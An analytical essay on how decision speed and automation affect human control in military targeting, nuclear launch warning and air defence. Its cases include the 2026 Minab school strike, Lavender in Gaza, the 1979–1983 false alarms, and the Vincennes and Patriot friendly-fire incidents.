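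The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Defense One, citing the New York Times, says it was fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. Commercial satellite images show walls and separate entrances by 2017, and brightly painted walls and a football pitch in 2018. The military's main targeting database still listed the site as a Guard facility. One analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to that database.

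The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* repeats another New York Times finding, that targeting staff used images about seven years old that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the other dates, since images from 2019 should have shown the walls. Perhaps the images were older than reported, or nobody recognized what they showed.

Either way, outdated data is the best-established cause. Every detailed account includes it, and the error had been in the database for years before anyone drew up a target list for the first day of this war.

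The evidence on why nobody caught the error comes mostly from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. They told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff had relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not say where this expectation came from. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that nothing shows its software was at fault. The staff's reliance on Maven resembles automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, though in the Minab case they seem to have trusted the machine to make a check that it was never making.

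Albergotti, writing six months earlier, blamed people and not AI. By this account, Minab would have been a deliberate target, which analysts choose in advance from intelligence and satellite photos. The military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. If reviewers had noticed anything odd, they could have asked for software to compare old and new images pixel by pixel. Albergotti's sources could not say whether anyone did, and they were partly describing normal practice rather than what happened that week. Both accounts can be right, because the mistake in the database was human and misplaced confidence in the software may have let it through.

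Bloomberg reported that staff fed the site into Maven with many others, and that it "emerged" as a recommended target for the first day. The account doesn't make clear whether the recommendation came from the software's ranking or an officer's judgement. No published evidence shows that an AI system mistook the school for a military building or decided to strike it.

The officials' second explanation was haste. The order for an overwhelming first blow shortened the time for finalizing targets, and staff used Maven to do in several minutes much of the list preparation that had once taken hours. Defense One goes further and infers that staff were choosing targets faster than they could verify them. That is plausible but not proved, because reviewers with more time would still have approved the same building unless they had used that time to get newer information than the old image.

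Albergotti points out that an internet search would have turned up the school. At ten minutes per site, as in the earlier example, 21 people could have compared 1,000 sites with current images in one eight-hour shift, which is little work compared with months of planning.

Most of the people whose job included such checks had gone. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Pentagon launched a programme in 2022 to reduce civilian harm, for example by mapping where civilians are before an attack, and that the Trump administration ended it in 2025. Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one. Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had left the team out of planning. Such a review was routine but not compulsory, and Bloomberg reported that it was unclear whether one would have raised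 doubts about the site.

A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to regard the strike as a war crime. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would apply. The Los Angeles Times reports that the mission found the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". The finding doesn't depend on how much AI was involved, because the duty to verify is the same whether a target comes from a spreadsheet or from Maven. The mission reached the same conclusion about a second US strike that day, and Yeung (2026) notes in *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime* that it also found possible crimes by Iran.

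The Pentagon's report could settle some of these questions. Officials told Bloomberg that it had been nearly complete for months, but in mid-October the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* says Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest. Until the report is published, any judgment of how much haste, staff cuts and reliance on Maven mattered depends on what anonymous officials chose to tell reporters.

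### Ukraine and Gaza

An observer told Army Technology that the decision cycle in Ukraine has fallen to five minutes at the tactical level and 30 at the operational level. The observer called this a common standard on both sides and credited the large number of sensors and the AI that distributes their data. These figures are one unnamed person's estimate and don't define where the cycle starts or ends, so they are best taken as a rough indication that it lasts minutes rather than hours.

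Computers may eventually do their part of the work in milliseconds. The same observer expects everything to happen that fast, but a small attack drone flying at 100 km/h takes six minutes to cover 10 km. Cutting a five-minute decision to a millisecond would therefore shorten the whole attack from 11 minutes to six. Ukrainian firms also have practical reasons to keep people involved. Air Force Times reports that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because so many are camouflaged, and that the drone companies it spoke to leave the final strike to a person.

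The shortest reported review, about 20 seconds per person, comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that rated how likely individual people were to be militants. The officers said that it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians early in the war, and that the army knew about 10% of the cases it marked were errors. One officer described using the 20 seconds mainly to confirm that the target was a man before authorizing a bombing.

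The Israeli military disputed this account. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also rejected any claim of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. The 20-second reviews described in the interviews could have happened despite that rule, but an outsider can't tell how common they were without the approval records.

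If the officer's description is accurate, the content of the check is more troubling than its length. Confirming that a target is male would catch a woman whom the system had marked by mistake, but not a male police officer or a man who had been given a militant's old phone, even if the check lasted twenty minutes.

The figures from these wars measure different things, although articles about AI and speed often line them up as if they were one trend.

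| Figure | What it measures | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | A tactical decision cycle in Ukraine | One unnamed observer in Army Technology |
| 86 seconds | Average gap between targets the US struck in Iran on day one | The Pentagon's total for 24 hours |
| 48 seconds | Average gap between US and Israeli strikes in the first 12 hours | A second-hand count from iHLS |
| 20 seconds | One officer's check of a person marked by Lavender | An interview in +972, disputed by the Israeli military |

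Only the 20 seconds is a report of how long someone spent reviewing a target.

### When speed is worth having

The argument for speed is strongest when the targets are launchers. A launcher that escapes can fire again at a base whose air defence crews may have two minutes to respond. If launchers stay in place for 20 minutes on average and leave at random times, a 30-minute kill chain reaches 22% of them before they leave, and a ten-minute one reaches 61%. The formula is the same as for an authorization that goes out of date.

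If a second analyst spends two minutes checking each target, the faster chain catches 55% of launchers, and about six in every 100 escape because of the check. Whether the check is worth that loss depends on how often the "launcher" turns out to be a fuel truck or a bus. Even with the check, a force that has cut its kill chain from 30 minutes to ten catches more than twice as many launchers as before.

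Buildings allow more time for checking, because a naval headquarters will be in the same place tomorrow. Its commanders and their equipment may move, though, and US planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, so there was a military reason to hit many sites at once. The planners could still have checked the sites in the preceding weeks and left any unchecked ones for the second day. The Israeli army could likewise have taken time to check the people on Lavender's list, at least when it knew where they lived.

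The most direct argument against speed, made in Lawfare, is that AI allows bad data to do more damage, faster. Wrong database entries are dangerous at any tempo, but a faster force acts on more of them before anyone has assessed the first day's results and found the pattern. If 1% of entries are wrong, a force that strikes 100 sites that day hits one wrong site on average, and a force that strikes 1,000 hits ten.

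The War on the Rocks essay distinguishes between whether a force could lawfully strike a target and whether it should. In British targeting practice, a legal adviser answers the first question and a policy adviser raises the second. A lawful strike on a commander, for example, might wreck secret ceasefire talks in which that commander is taking part. Software can't look up whether a strike is wise, and a staff working through hundreds of targets may never get round to asking. The essay recommends that militaries decide now which judgements stay with people, and that they use AI as a standing critic to test each proposed target against legal, ethical and strategic objections, though it doesn't call for them to give up the speed.

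A narrow version of this already exists. After Minab, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions have already caught some anomalies. Some Centcom staff had assumed in February that they were already getting this check. How well it works will depend on the data it can access. The analyst's 2019 remarks about the Minab site were in a separate system, so a program that reads only the main targeting database would still miss them.

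## Minutes with nuclear weapons: warning and retaliation

An American president who learned of a Russian missile attack might have seven minutes to decide whether to launch the land-based US nuclear missiles before the attack destroyed them. Judged by tempo alone, this decision would be a candidate for automation. The officer who rated nuclear retargeting for Walsh and colleagues gave it 3 for tempo, but also 4, the top rating, for operational risks and benefits. None of the other nine processes got a 4 in that category.

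The short deadline does not justify automatic action here, because launching by mistake would be worse than missing the deadline. A president who waits too long may lose many land-based missiles but still has submarines at sea. Launching on a false alarm would start a nuclear war, since the missiles cannot be called back.

### From launch to impact

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair 2019) sets out the American timetable for responding to an attack by Russian land-based missiles. Bruce Blair was a missile launch officer before he became a researcher.

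| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–1 | Satellites detect the heat of the rockets |
| 1–4 | Warning teams judge whether the threat is real |
| 4–9 | Staff reach the president and call the advisers |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces, briefs the president |
| 10–17 | The president decides, while radars pick up the missiles at 10–15 |
| 17–20 | The president proves their identity with codes, and the Pentagon sends the order |
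| 20–22 | Crews check the order and unlock their missiles |
| 22–27 | The missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads land |

The president has the full seven minutes to decide only if every earlier step runs on time. If staff need four extra minutes to find the president, three remain. Waiting for radar also shortens the time. Radars are the first independent check on the satellites, because they detect the missiles themselves rather than the heat of the launch. If they report at 15 minutes, a president who waits for them has two minutes left. Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* likewise allows two or three minutes at best. NTI's longer figure of 18 to 28 minutes covers the warning and the briefing as well as the president's decision.

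Missiles from a submarine near the coast can arrive much sooner. In the 1960s, US radars could give three to seven minutes' warning of them, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). In Blair's timetable, the steps before and after the president's decision take a total of 20 minutes, so if warheads reach the silos sooner than that, even an instant decision would come too late to launch the whole force. Blair adds that cruise missiles from a submarine might not be detected at all.

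The president can order a nuclear strike without the agreement of military advisers or Congress, and neither can overrule the order (Congressional Research Service, 2024). Blair notes that advisers sometimes fail to join the call in time, and that those who do only listen unless the president asks for their views.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, a test scenario got into the live computers at NORAD, the US–Canadian command that collects missile warnings. Screens there and at other command posts showed a mass Soviet attack, with 1,400 missiles by one count. According to Defense Secretary Harold Brown's memo to President Carter, attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), the display showed more than 200 missiles launched from submarines, but the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected none. Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command,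 which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, could see the sensor data directly and noticed the mismatch within a minute.

Brown says they judged the attack false in under six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes until NORAD was confident. By then ten fighters had taken off, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without him. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces raised their alert, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says that missile crews did and that bomber crews went to their aircraft. NORAD's commander later admitted that engineers could not reproduce exactly how the test data had got through.

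A failing 46-cent chip caused the alarms of June 1980. NORAD constantly tested its lines by sending the other command posts a message in the format of an attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip turned some of the zeros into twos.

*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs the night of 3 June from declassified documents. At 2:25 a.m. Strategic Air Command's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later 200. Two minutes into the alarm, the duty controller ordered bomber crews to start their engines. NORAD gave the all-clear a minute later, but the false numbers kept coming, and a Pentagon display showed 220 missiles as having already landed. After 24 minutes the Pentagon's duty officer called a conference of more senior officials, and a command aircraft in the Pacific took off. The incident ended after 33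 minutes, longer than a real missile would have taken to arrive.

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report to the Senate (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), lists the officers' good reasons for doubt. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and the numbers differed between command posts. NORAD, however, had no screen showing what it was sending to the other command posts. The fault returned on 6 June, while engineers were trying to reproduce it, and Strategic Air Command sent its crews to the bombers again.

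One of these alarms nearly reached Carter. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, recounts that national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski was told of 2,200 missiles, was convinced the United States had to strike back, and was a minute from calling the president when he learned that other sensors showed nothing. The Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The figure of 2,200 fits the June date better, because the faulty chip behind that alarm produced numbers made of twos and zeros.

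### The Soviet alarm of 1983

Soviet radars could give leaders about 15 minutes' warning. By 1983, the Soviet Union had recently added satellites to extend this to perhaps 30 minutes. On 26 September that year, the satellites produced a false alarm. The computer reported one launch, then more, up to five. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), the likely cause was sunlight reflecting off high clouds above a missile base in Montana, in a rare alignment of sun, clouds and satellite.

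Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, reasoned that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. He also had reason to distrust the software. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) says that adjusting it was most of his job and that it had entered service before it was fully ready. A news report quoted by Daily Kos says he decided in less than five minutes, partly on a guess. Ground radars also showed no missiles, but they would have detected real ones only some minutes later, so they may have confirmed his decision rather than prompted it.

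Even if Petrov had reported the alarm as real, Soviet leaders would probably have waited for explosions on Soviet soil before launching. Several levels of command stood above the satellite centre, and Soviet planners had built their forces to absorb an attack and retaliate afterwards. The popular story that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war therefore overstates his role.

### How much the record proves

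These cases are weak evidence that people will reliably catch what machines get wrong. Petrov's rule would have failed in November 1979, when the screens showed the massive attack he had learned to expect. The officers that day were right because they could compare the display with separate data from the sensors. Without those data, they would have had little to go on.

The record of officers' judgments is also short. Hart and Goldwater count four alarms in 1979 and the first half of 1980 that reached a threat assessment conference, the level below the one that brings in the president. Officers judged all four correctly, but a person guessing by coin toss would have a 1 in 16 chance of doing the same.

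They were also lucky in their timing. One of the four, in March 1980, concerned real missiles that a Soviet submarine force had fired in training. One missile's possible path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. If the chip had failed that night, officers would have seen false numbers on one display and real launches on another. The political scientist Scott Sagan makes a similar argument about alarms that coincide with missile tests or a political crisis.

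Podvig concludes that having a human in the loop guarantees little, because operators follow checklists. On 3 June, operators gave great weight to a screen of random numbers even though they had sensor data showing no attack. They sounded the alarm again on 6 June, although they knew that the system was producing errors.

### Perimeter

Soviet leaders had another reason to hurry, since a first strike might kill them before they could order a reply. Perimeter, a system developed in the 1980s, let them authorize retaliation in advance. The Archive describes it as semi-automatic. Under set conditions, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with political and military leaders, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch special rockets that would transmit launch orders to the missiles in their silos.

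A leader who trusts such a system can wait when a warning is doubtful, because retaliation no longer depends on the leader's survival. The risk is then that the system's conditions for retaliation are met by mistake. A nuclear accident during a communications failure might resemble a strike that had killed the leadership, and the officers in the bunker would have no one to ask. Blair was uneasy that Perimeter relied on so few people and so much automation to give launch orders.

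Little else about Perimeter is certain. It may have been in operation as late as the early 1990s, and the Archive says that only Russian declassification could show how it developed. How freely the bunker crew could refuse to launch is unclear from the public account. But that account does include a crew, so descriptions of Perimeter as a fully automatic "doomsday machine" go beyond the evidence.

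### Whether AI would buy time

The case for AI in early warning is that processing sensor data faster and more accurately would leave leaders more of the half hour to decide. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) doubt this in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*. They argue that a system with good average accuracy can still produce a rare false detection, which could be catastrophic, so somebody has to check each alarm. Checking may use up the time gained, especially when it is hard to see how the software reached its answer. Such systems can also make mistakes that a person looking at the same data would not.

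On Blair's timetable, faster assessment would give the president little extra time. The satellites need about a minute to detect a launch, and the warning teams finish their first assessment at four minutes. Software that assessed the data instantly would save three minutes, giving the president ten minutes instead of seven. An officer who spent three minutes checking its answer would cancel the gain, and the radars would not report any earlier. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress required, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) estimate that even perfect detection would add only "seconds or minutes".

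The software is hard to trust because real attacks are so rare. In 1979 the warning system produced 1,622 events that called for at least a routine conference. At that rate, a program that mistook one such event in 10,000 for an attack would raise a false alarm about every six years. If real attacks came once in 1,000 years on average, more than 99% of its alarms would be false, even if it never missed an attack. Showing that its false-alarm rate was that low would take about 30,000 events without a mistake, or 18 years at the 1979 rate. Engineers could use only simulations to test how often it would miss a real attack, since no such attack has ever happened.

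An AI display could also be harder to doubt than the random digits shown in 1980. Podvig imagines a screen that shows a sophisticated assessment instead. Calling NORAD would not help if nobody there knew how the software had produced the assessment.

Software looks more useful for comparing displays with the raw sensor data, which duty officers at Strategic Air Command had to do by hand after June 1980, and for watching for unusual movements of nuclear forces in the days before an attack. Chambers and colleagues want better warning of this kind and regard its false alarms as manageable, because one would lead to planning, not a launch.

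### Promises of human control

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, meeting in Lima, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement, not a treaty, and it set up no way to check compliance. Amoroso and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the major nuclear powers seem to agree on the principle, but that nuclear states have not ruled out using AI to detect launches or choose a response.

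A promise that covers only the decision therefore leaves out much of what shapes it. A president who ordered a launch because of a mistaken AI assessment would still have made the decision. Antony Blinken, Biden's secretary of state, had earlier said more broadly that AI should not be "in the loop" on how and when to use nuclear weapons. Read strictly, that would also exclude AI from the warning system.

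### Removing the deadline

The seven-minute limit applies only to missiles that an attack could destroy in their silos. In Blair's timetable, US submarines begin firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, when warheads have already landed, and bombers attack hours later. If the submarines and bombers can retaliate without the silo-based missiles, the president can wait. Waiting could add hours to the time available for a decision, whereas faster warning software would add three minutes. It would also reveal a false alarm, because no warheads would have landed after half an hour.

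Chambers and colleagues write that successive US administrations have had a policy of not relying on launch under warning. They judge that submarines on patrol are highly survivable and that a small attack on the silos would put little pressure on a president, because hundreds of land-based missiles would remain. A massive attack would create more pressure. Mobile land-based missiles would reduce the pressure, but the Obama administration considered them and decided against them.

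Retaliation requires someone who can order it as well as weapons that survive the attack. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) warns that if the president died before acting, getting a usable decision from a successor would be very difficult. Chambers and colleagues therefore give survivable command posts and communications as much priority as the weapons themselves.

They would nevertheless keep the option of launching quickly, because an enemy who knew the missiles would stay in their silos could plan to destroy them there. If both countries had taken missiles off alert, each might also rush to put them back on alert in a crisis. Blair and other critics reply that keeping missiles ready to fire within minutes makes a false warning far more dangerous. The two camps are weighing the chance of a deliberate first strike against the chance of a mistaken launch, and nobody has good data on either.

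Keeping the option of a quick launch does not oblige a president to use it. An enemy planning a first strike would still have to allow for a quick launch, even if the president had privately resolved to wait. But a president who has never thought about whether to launch quickly would face that decision for the first time with seven minutes left, so Chambers and colleagues recommend regular exercises for senior advisers and, if possible, the president.

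## Seconds: air and missile defence

Since the 1980s, air defence crews have had weapons that can fire without human approval, because there is little time for discussion at the end of an interception. On RAND's scale, coordinating air defence takes minutes, which gives officers time to decide which battery covers which sector, tell friendly aircraft where to fly, and choose how much to automate. A crew may have only seconds to fire, as in the case of the ship facing a missile at 900 m/s.

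### The steps of an engagement

| Step | What happens | What people can set beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Radar picks out an echo from the background | Where to search |
| Track | The computer joins successive echoes into a path | How good a track must be before anyone acts on it |
| Classify | The computer compares the path and any identity code with its criteria | The criteria, the codes and the safe air corridors |
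| Rank | The computer estimates what each threat will hit, and when | What to defend first and what to let fall |
| Assign | The computer picks a gun or launcher | How many shots to use on each target |
| Fire | The weapon fires | The mode, and the area where it may fire |
| Assess | Radar shows whether the target is still coming | Whether to fire again |

The identity codes come from IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query that an aircraft's transponder answers automatically. A wrong or missing answer does not prove that the aircraft is hostile, because transponders fail.

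Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy fits to ships as a last defence, can carry out all seven steps by itself. Its range is about 1.5 km, which a missile travelling at 300 m/s covers in five seconds, so a person cannot usefully approve each burst.

Aegis, the combat system on US cruisers and destroyers, and the Army's Patriot watch a much larger area. Their computers carry out most of the steps up to the choice of weapon, though people make or confirm many of the identifications. Operators then choose between a semi-automatic mode, in which a person must approve an action before the system takes it, and an automatic mode, in which the system acts on its own while people supervise.

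The mode determines what happens when an operator does nothing. Suppose a system marks 100 tracks as hostile, but only 95 are enemy missiles and the other five are friendly aircraft. If the operator has no time to deal with 20 of the tracks, those 20 will include, on average, 19 missiles and one aircraft. A weapon that needs approval will fire at none of the 20, so the missiles get through and the aircraft is safe. A weapon that fires unless the operator stops it will shoot at all 20, including the friendly aircraft.

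The captain of an Aegis ship can set it to fire automatically at tracks that fit a narrow advance authorization and to wait for approval on everything else. According to the War on the Rocks essay, such narrow settings, chosen by people in advance, are the main difference between automated air defence and newer uses of AI in targeting. How well that distinction holds depends on how narrow the settings are and whether the data behind them are right.

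### The airliner and the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military and civilian aircraft shared. Seven minutes later the Vincennes shot down the airliner with two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard.

The fullest official account is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The captain, Will Rogers, first heard of the aircraft as a possible threat about 3 minutes 40 seconds before deciding to fire. He was directing the fight with the gunboats at the time. One of the ship's two guns had jammed, and the ship was turning hard at 30 knots to bring the other to bear. General George Crist, the head of Centcom, judged that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide.

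The ship's computer correctly recorded throughout that the aircraft was climbing steadily and sending a civilian code, but the crew told the captain something different. The identification supervisor had selected the airliner as it left the airport, but the IFF equipment kept querying the area around the runway for almost 90 seconds, because an operator had to move the query area by hand. It picked up a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, probably from a military aircraft on the ground. The supervisor announced a possible F-14, and another sailor put that label on the large screens.

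When the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away, a petty officer began to report that it was descending, although his console would have shown it climbing. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats repeated the report without checking his own console, and the large screens that Rogers relied on could not show altitude. Navy medical specialists suggested that the petty officer, already convinced of an attack, had unconsciously fitted the data to what he expected.

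One officer jumped up and said the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge the warning. The captain of the frigate Sides, 18 miles away, judged the same aircraft no threat, though it was not flying towards his ship.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Crist thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, thought it unlikely to have been decisive, because the first false report came only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision. By then the aircraft had taken off from a military field, was heading for the ship and had not answered repeated warnings, probably because the pilots were too busy after take-off to monitor the emergency frequency. The investigators wrote that Rogers "might not have engaged" on the system's data alone. The US military was investigating itself and found nobody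 culpable, but the ship's data tapes are good evidence that the airliner never descended.

Time was short, but the crew had minutes, and reading an altitude takes a second or two. The failure was mainly in the displays and in how the crew checked one another's reports. Automatic firing might not have saved the airliner, because the crew had already labelled it an F-14, and a rule to fire at hostile aircraft inside ten miles would have applied to it. More automation elsewhere would have helped. The investigators recommended redesigning the large screens to show altitude and finding a way to make the IFF query follow the selected aircraft.

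### Patriot in 2003

Fifteen years later, a US Patriot crew had the opposite problem, because the computer was wrong. On the night of 22 March 2003, the crew's battery shot down a British Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both people on board. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for one coming straight at them, got no IFF reply, and fired.

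The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists several causes. The criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to include a descending jet, because they covered missiles from all over the world instead of the few that Iraq might have had. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit did not show. Unencrypted IFF might still have identified the jet, but the battery had not loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring unit and could not see the wider air picture.

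The inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. ARI puts the whole episode at less than ten seconds, but the inquiry had the flight recorder and witness statements, so its figure is better. That figure makes the incident a weaker argument for a five-second minimum, because the crew had 12 times as long and still fired at a friendly aircraft. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice with false alarms. If the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the system would probably have reclassified it.

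| | Vincennes, 1988 | Tornado, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 minutes 40 seconds from the captain's first warning | About one minute |
| Information | Correct in the computer, wrong in the crew's reports | No IFF reply and no view of the wider air picture |
| Display | No altitude on the large screens | The symbol for an incoming missile |
| Training | An inexperienced officer coordinated the air defence | Crew learned to trust the system |
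| What would have helped | Automatic checks on what the crew reported | Narrower criteria, a data link and a reason to doubt the symbol |

Eleven days later, Patriot missiles killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying an F/A-18. According to a 2004 Washington Post report reposted by the AI Incident Database, a military investigation blamed operators at two batteries, who had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile.

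The U.S. Army Research Laboratory puts the friendly-fire rate at 18% of Patriot's engagements in the invasion. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriot destroyed nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, and two friendly aircraft out of 11 engagements is 18%. A system can reach that rate even if it rarely makes mistakes. Suppose friendly aircraft fly past the batteries 10,000 times and the system mistakes one in 5,000 for a target. It would then mark two friendly aircraft and nine real missiles, so 18% of its targets would be friendly.

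The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and concluded, according to SpaceNews, that the systems had too much autonomy and that operators should have played a larger part in choosing targets. The board also criticized poor identification equipment and the failure to combine Patriot's data with data from other sensors. The problem was not new, and Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the board as "puzzled as to why this deficiency never garners enough resolve" for a proper fix.

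An Army assessment of the crews reached a similar view. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* says their main failing was loss of effective control, and calls for more expert crews as well as a rethink of the automation. Expertise and information are the important parts of that advice. People did approve the Tornado shot, but they had almost no information that the computer lacked, and removing the automatic mode would not have given them another source of it.

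### Friendly fire in the 2026 Gulf war

At about 7 a.m. on 2 March 2026, the third day of the war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the episode who suspect that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was responsible. Janes says the claim that a single F/A-18 shot down all three is uncorroborated.

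The second known shootdown came on 4 December, when an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. Centcom's preliminary finding is that another US aircraft targeted the jet by mistake after several Iranian drone and missile attacks (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). The pilot is in good condition, and the investigation continues. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, notes that the Pentagon will now call such cases "incorrect targeting" instead of "friendly fire", which may make older and newer records harder to compare.

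Neither case is good evidence about automated air defence, because in both the suspected or officially named shooter is another aircraft, and none of these accounts describes a weapon firing in an automatic mode. As in the earlier cases, someone made the mistake while real attacks were under way or had just happened. The day before the F-15Es went down, an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait. Attacks were also under way or recent in the Red Sea in December 2024, when the cruiser Gettysburg shot down one US Navy F/A-18 and narrowly missed another. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the incident to many problems, some of them systemic.

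A Patriot interceptor probably caused serious damage on the ground in Bahrain. On 9 March an explosion over homes on the island of Sitra injured 32 people, and Centcom said an Iranian drone had hit the neighbourhood. Twelve days later Bahrain acknowledged that a Patriot was involved and said it had hit a drone in the air, according to Reuters' *Patriot missile involved in Bahrain blast likely US-operated, analysis finds* (2026). Neither the US nor Bahrain has produced evidence of a drone, and Lewis, Duitsman and Lair (2026), in *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, found no drone debris in the images they studied. They concluded with moderate-to-high confidence that the interceptor was US-operated, and believe its explosion at low altitude caused most of the damage.

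Whether or not there was a drone, the blast shows that even a correct classification does not make a shot safe. An operator with seconds to act can't work out which streets lie under the interceptor's path. Planners can work this out beforehand and mark the directions in which a battery may not fire low.

### Drone swarms

A single attack drone is slow enough for a person to deal with, since it takes five minutes to cover 15 km at 180 km/h. Sixty drones together can saturate the defences, because the defenders may run out of weapons, ammunition or attention before they run out of time for any one drone.

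Suppose radar detects 60 drones at 15 km, the defenders' guns reach 6 km, and each gun takes ten seconds to destroy a drone. The drones are within reach for two minutes, so one gun can destroy 12 and three guns can destroy 36. With three guns, the other 24 get through no matter how quickly decisions are made. An operator who starts when the drones appear on radar and spends five seconds on each will approve 36 in the three minutes before the first comes within range, so removing the operator would not stop any more drones. With five guns, which could in principle destroy all 60, the operator can only just keep up. With faster guns or a larger swarm, approval would become the bottleneck.

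The operator could also approve firing on the swarm as a group, as with the eight missiles, but the defenders may have their own drones in the air, and small drones often carry no IFF transponder.

Ammunition needs as much attention as speed. A battery with 32 interceptors that fires two at each target runs out after 16 targets, and an enemy can send cheap drones or decoys first and ballistic missiles afterwards. An automatic mode that fires at every target that meets its criteria will use up the interceptors sooner. Reuters calls the use of costly weapons against far cheaper drones a defining feature of the 2026 war. On the night of the Sitra explosion, Bahrain's defences did not stop strikes on a nearby refinery.

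Ranking threats well saves interceptors. In 2003, Patriot crews did not fire at six Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land. Software can predict an impact point faster than a person can, but officers have to decide beforehand which places they are willing to leave undefended and how many interceptors to hold back for the next wave.

### Golden Dome

Golden Dome is a planned missile defence system for the United States. President Trump ordered it in January 2025 under the name Iron Dome for America. In May 2025 he put the cost at $175 billion and promised a working system by the end of his term. The plan combines ground-based defences with interceptors in orbit, and the Space Force began awarding contracts for prototype orbital interceptors in late 2025. Some of the orbital interceptors would strike a missile during its boost phase, while its engines are still burning.

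Hitting a missile that early has advantages because the missile is bright, comparatively slow at first, and has not yet released its warheads or decoys. Once the engines stop, the warheads coast through space for perhaps 20 minutes. This gives people time to decide, but light decoys follow the same path and are hard to distinguish from the warheads.

A solid-fuel intercontinental missile burns for about three minutes. Satellites need roughly a minute to detect it, which leaves about 120 seconds to decide whether to fire and for an orbiting interceptor to reach it. If the interceptor averages 5 km/s, every second spent deciding shortens its reach by 5 km. The area it can cover shrinks with the square of its reach, so the defence needs more interceptors in orbit to avoid gaps.

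| Time for a person to decide | Reach | Interceptors needed, compared with no decision time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600 km | 1 |
| 10 seconds | 550 km | 1.2 times |
| 30 seconds | 450 km | 1.8 times |
| 60 seconds | 300 km | 4 times |

These are round numbers, and a real design would have less time, because the interceptor has to hit well before the engines stop. But they show that whether there is time for approval before action depends on cost as well as physics, since a government could give its officers 30 seconds to decide by launching about 80% more interceptors.

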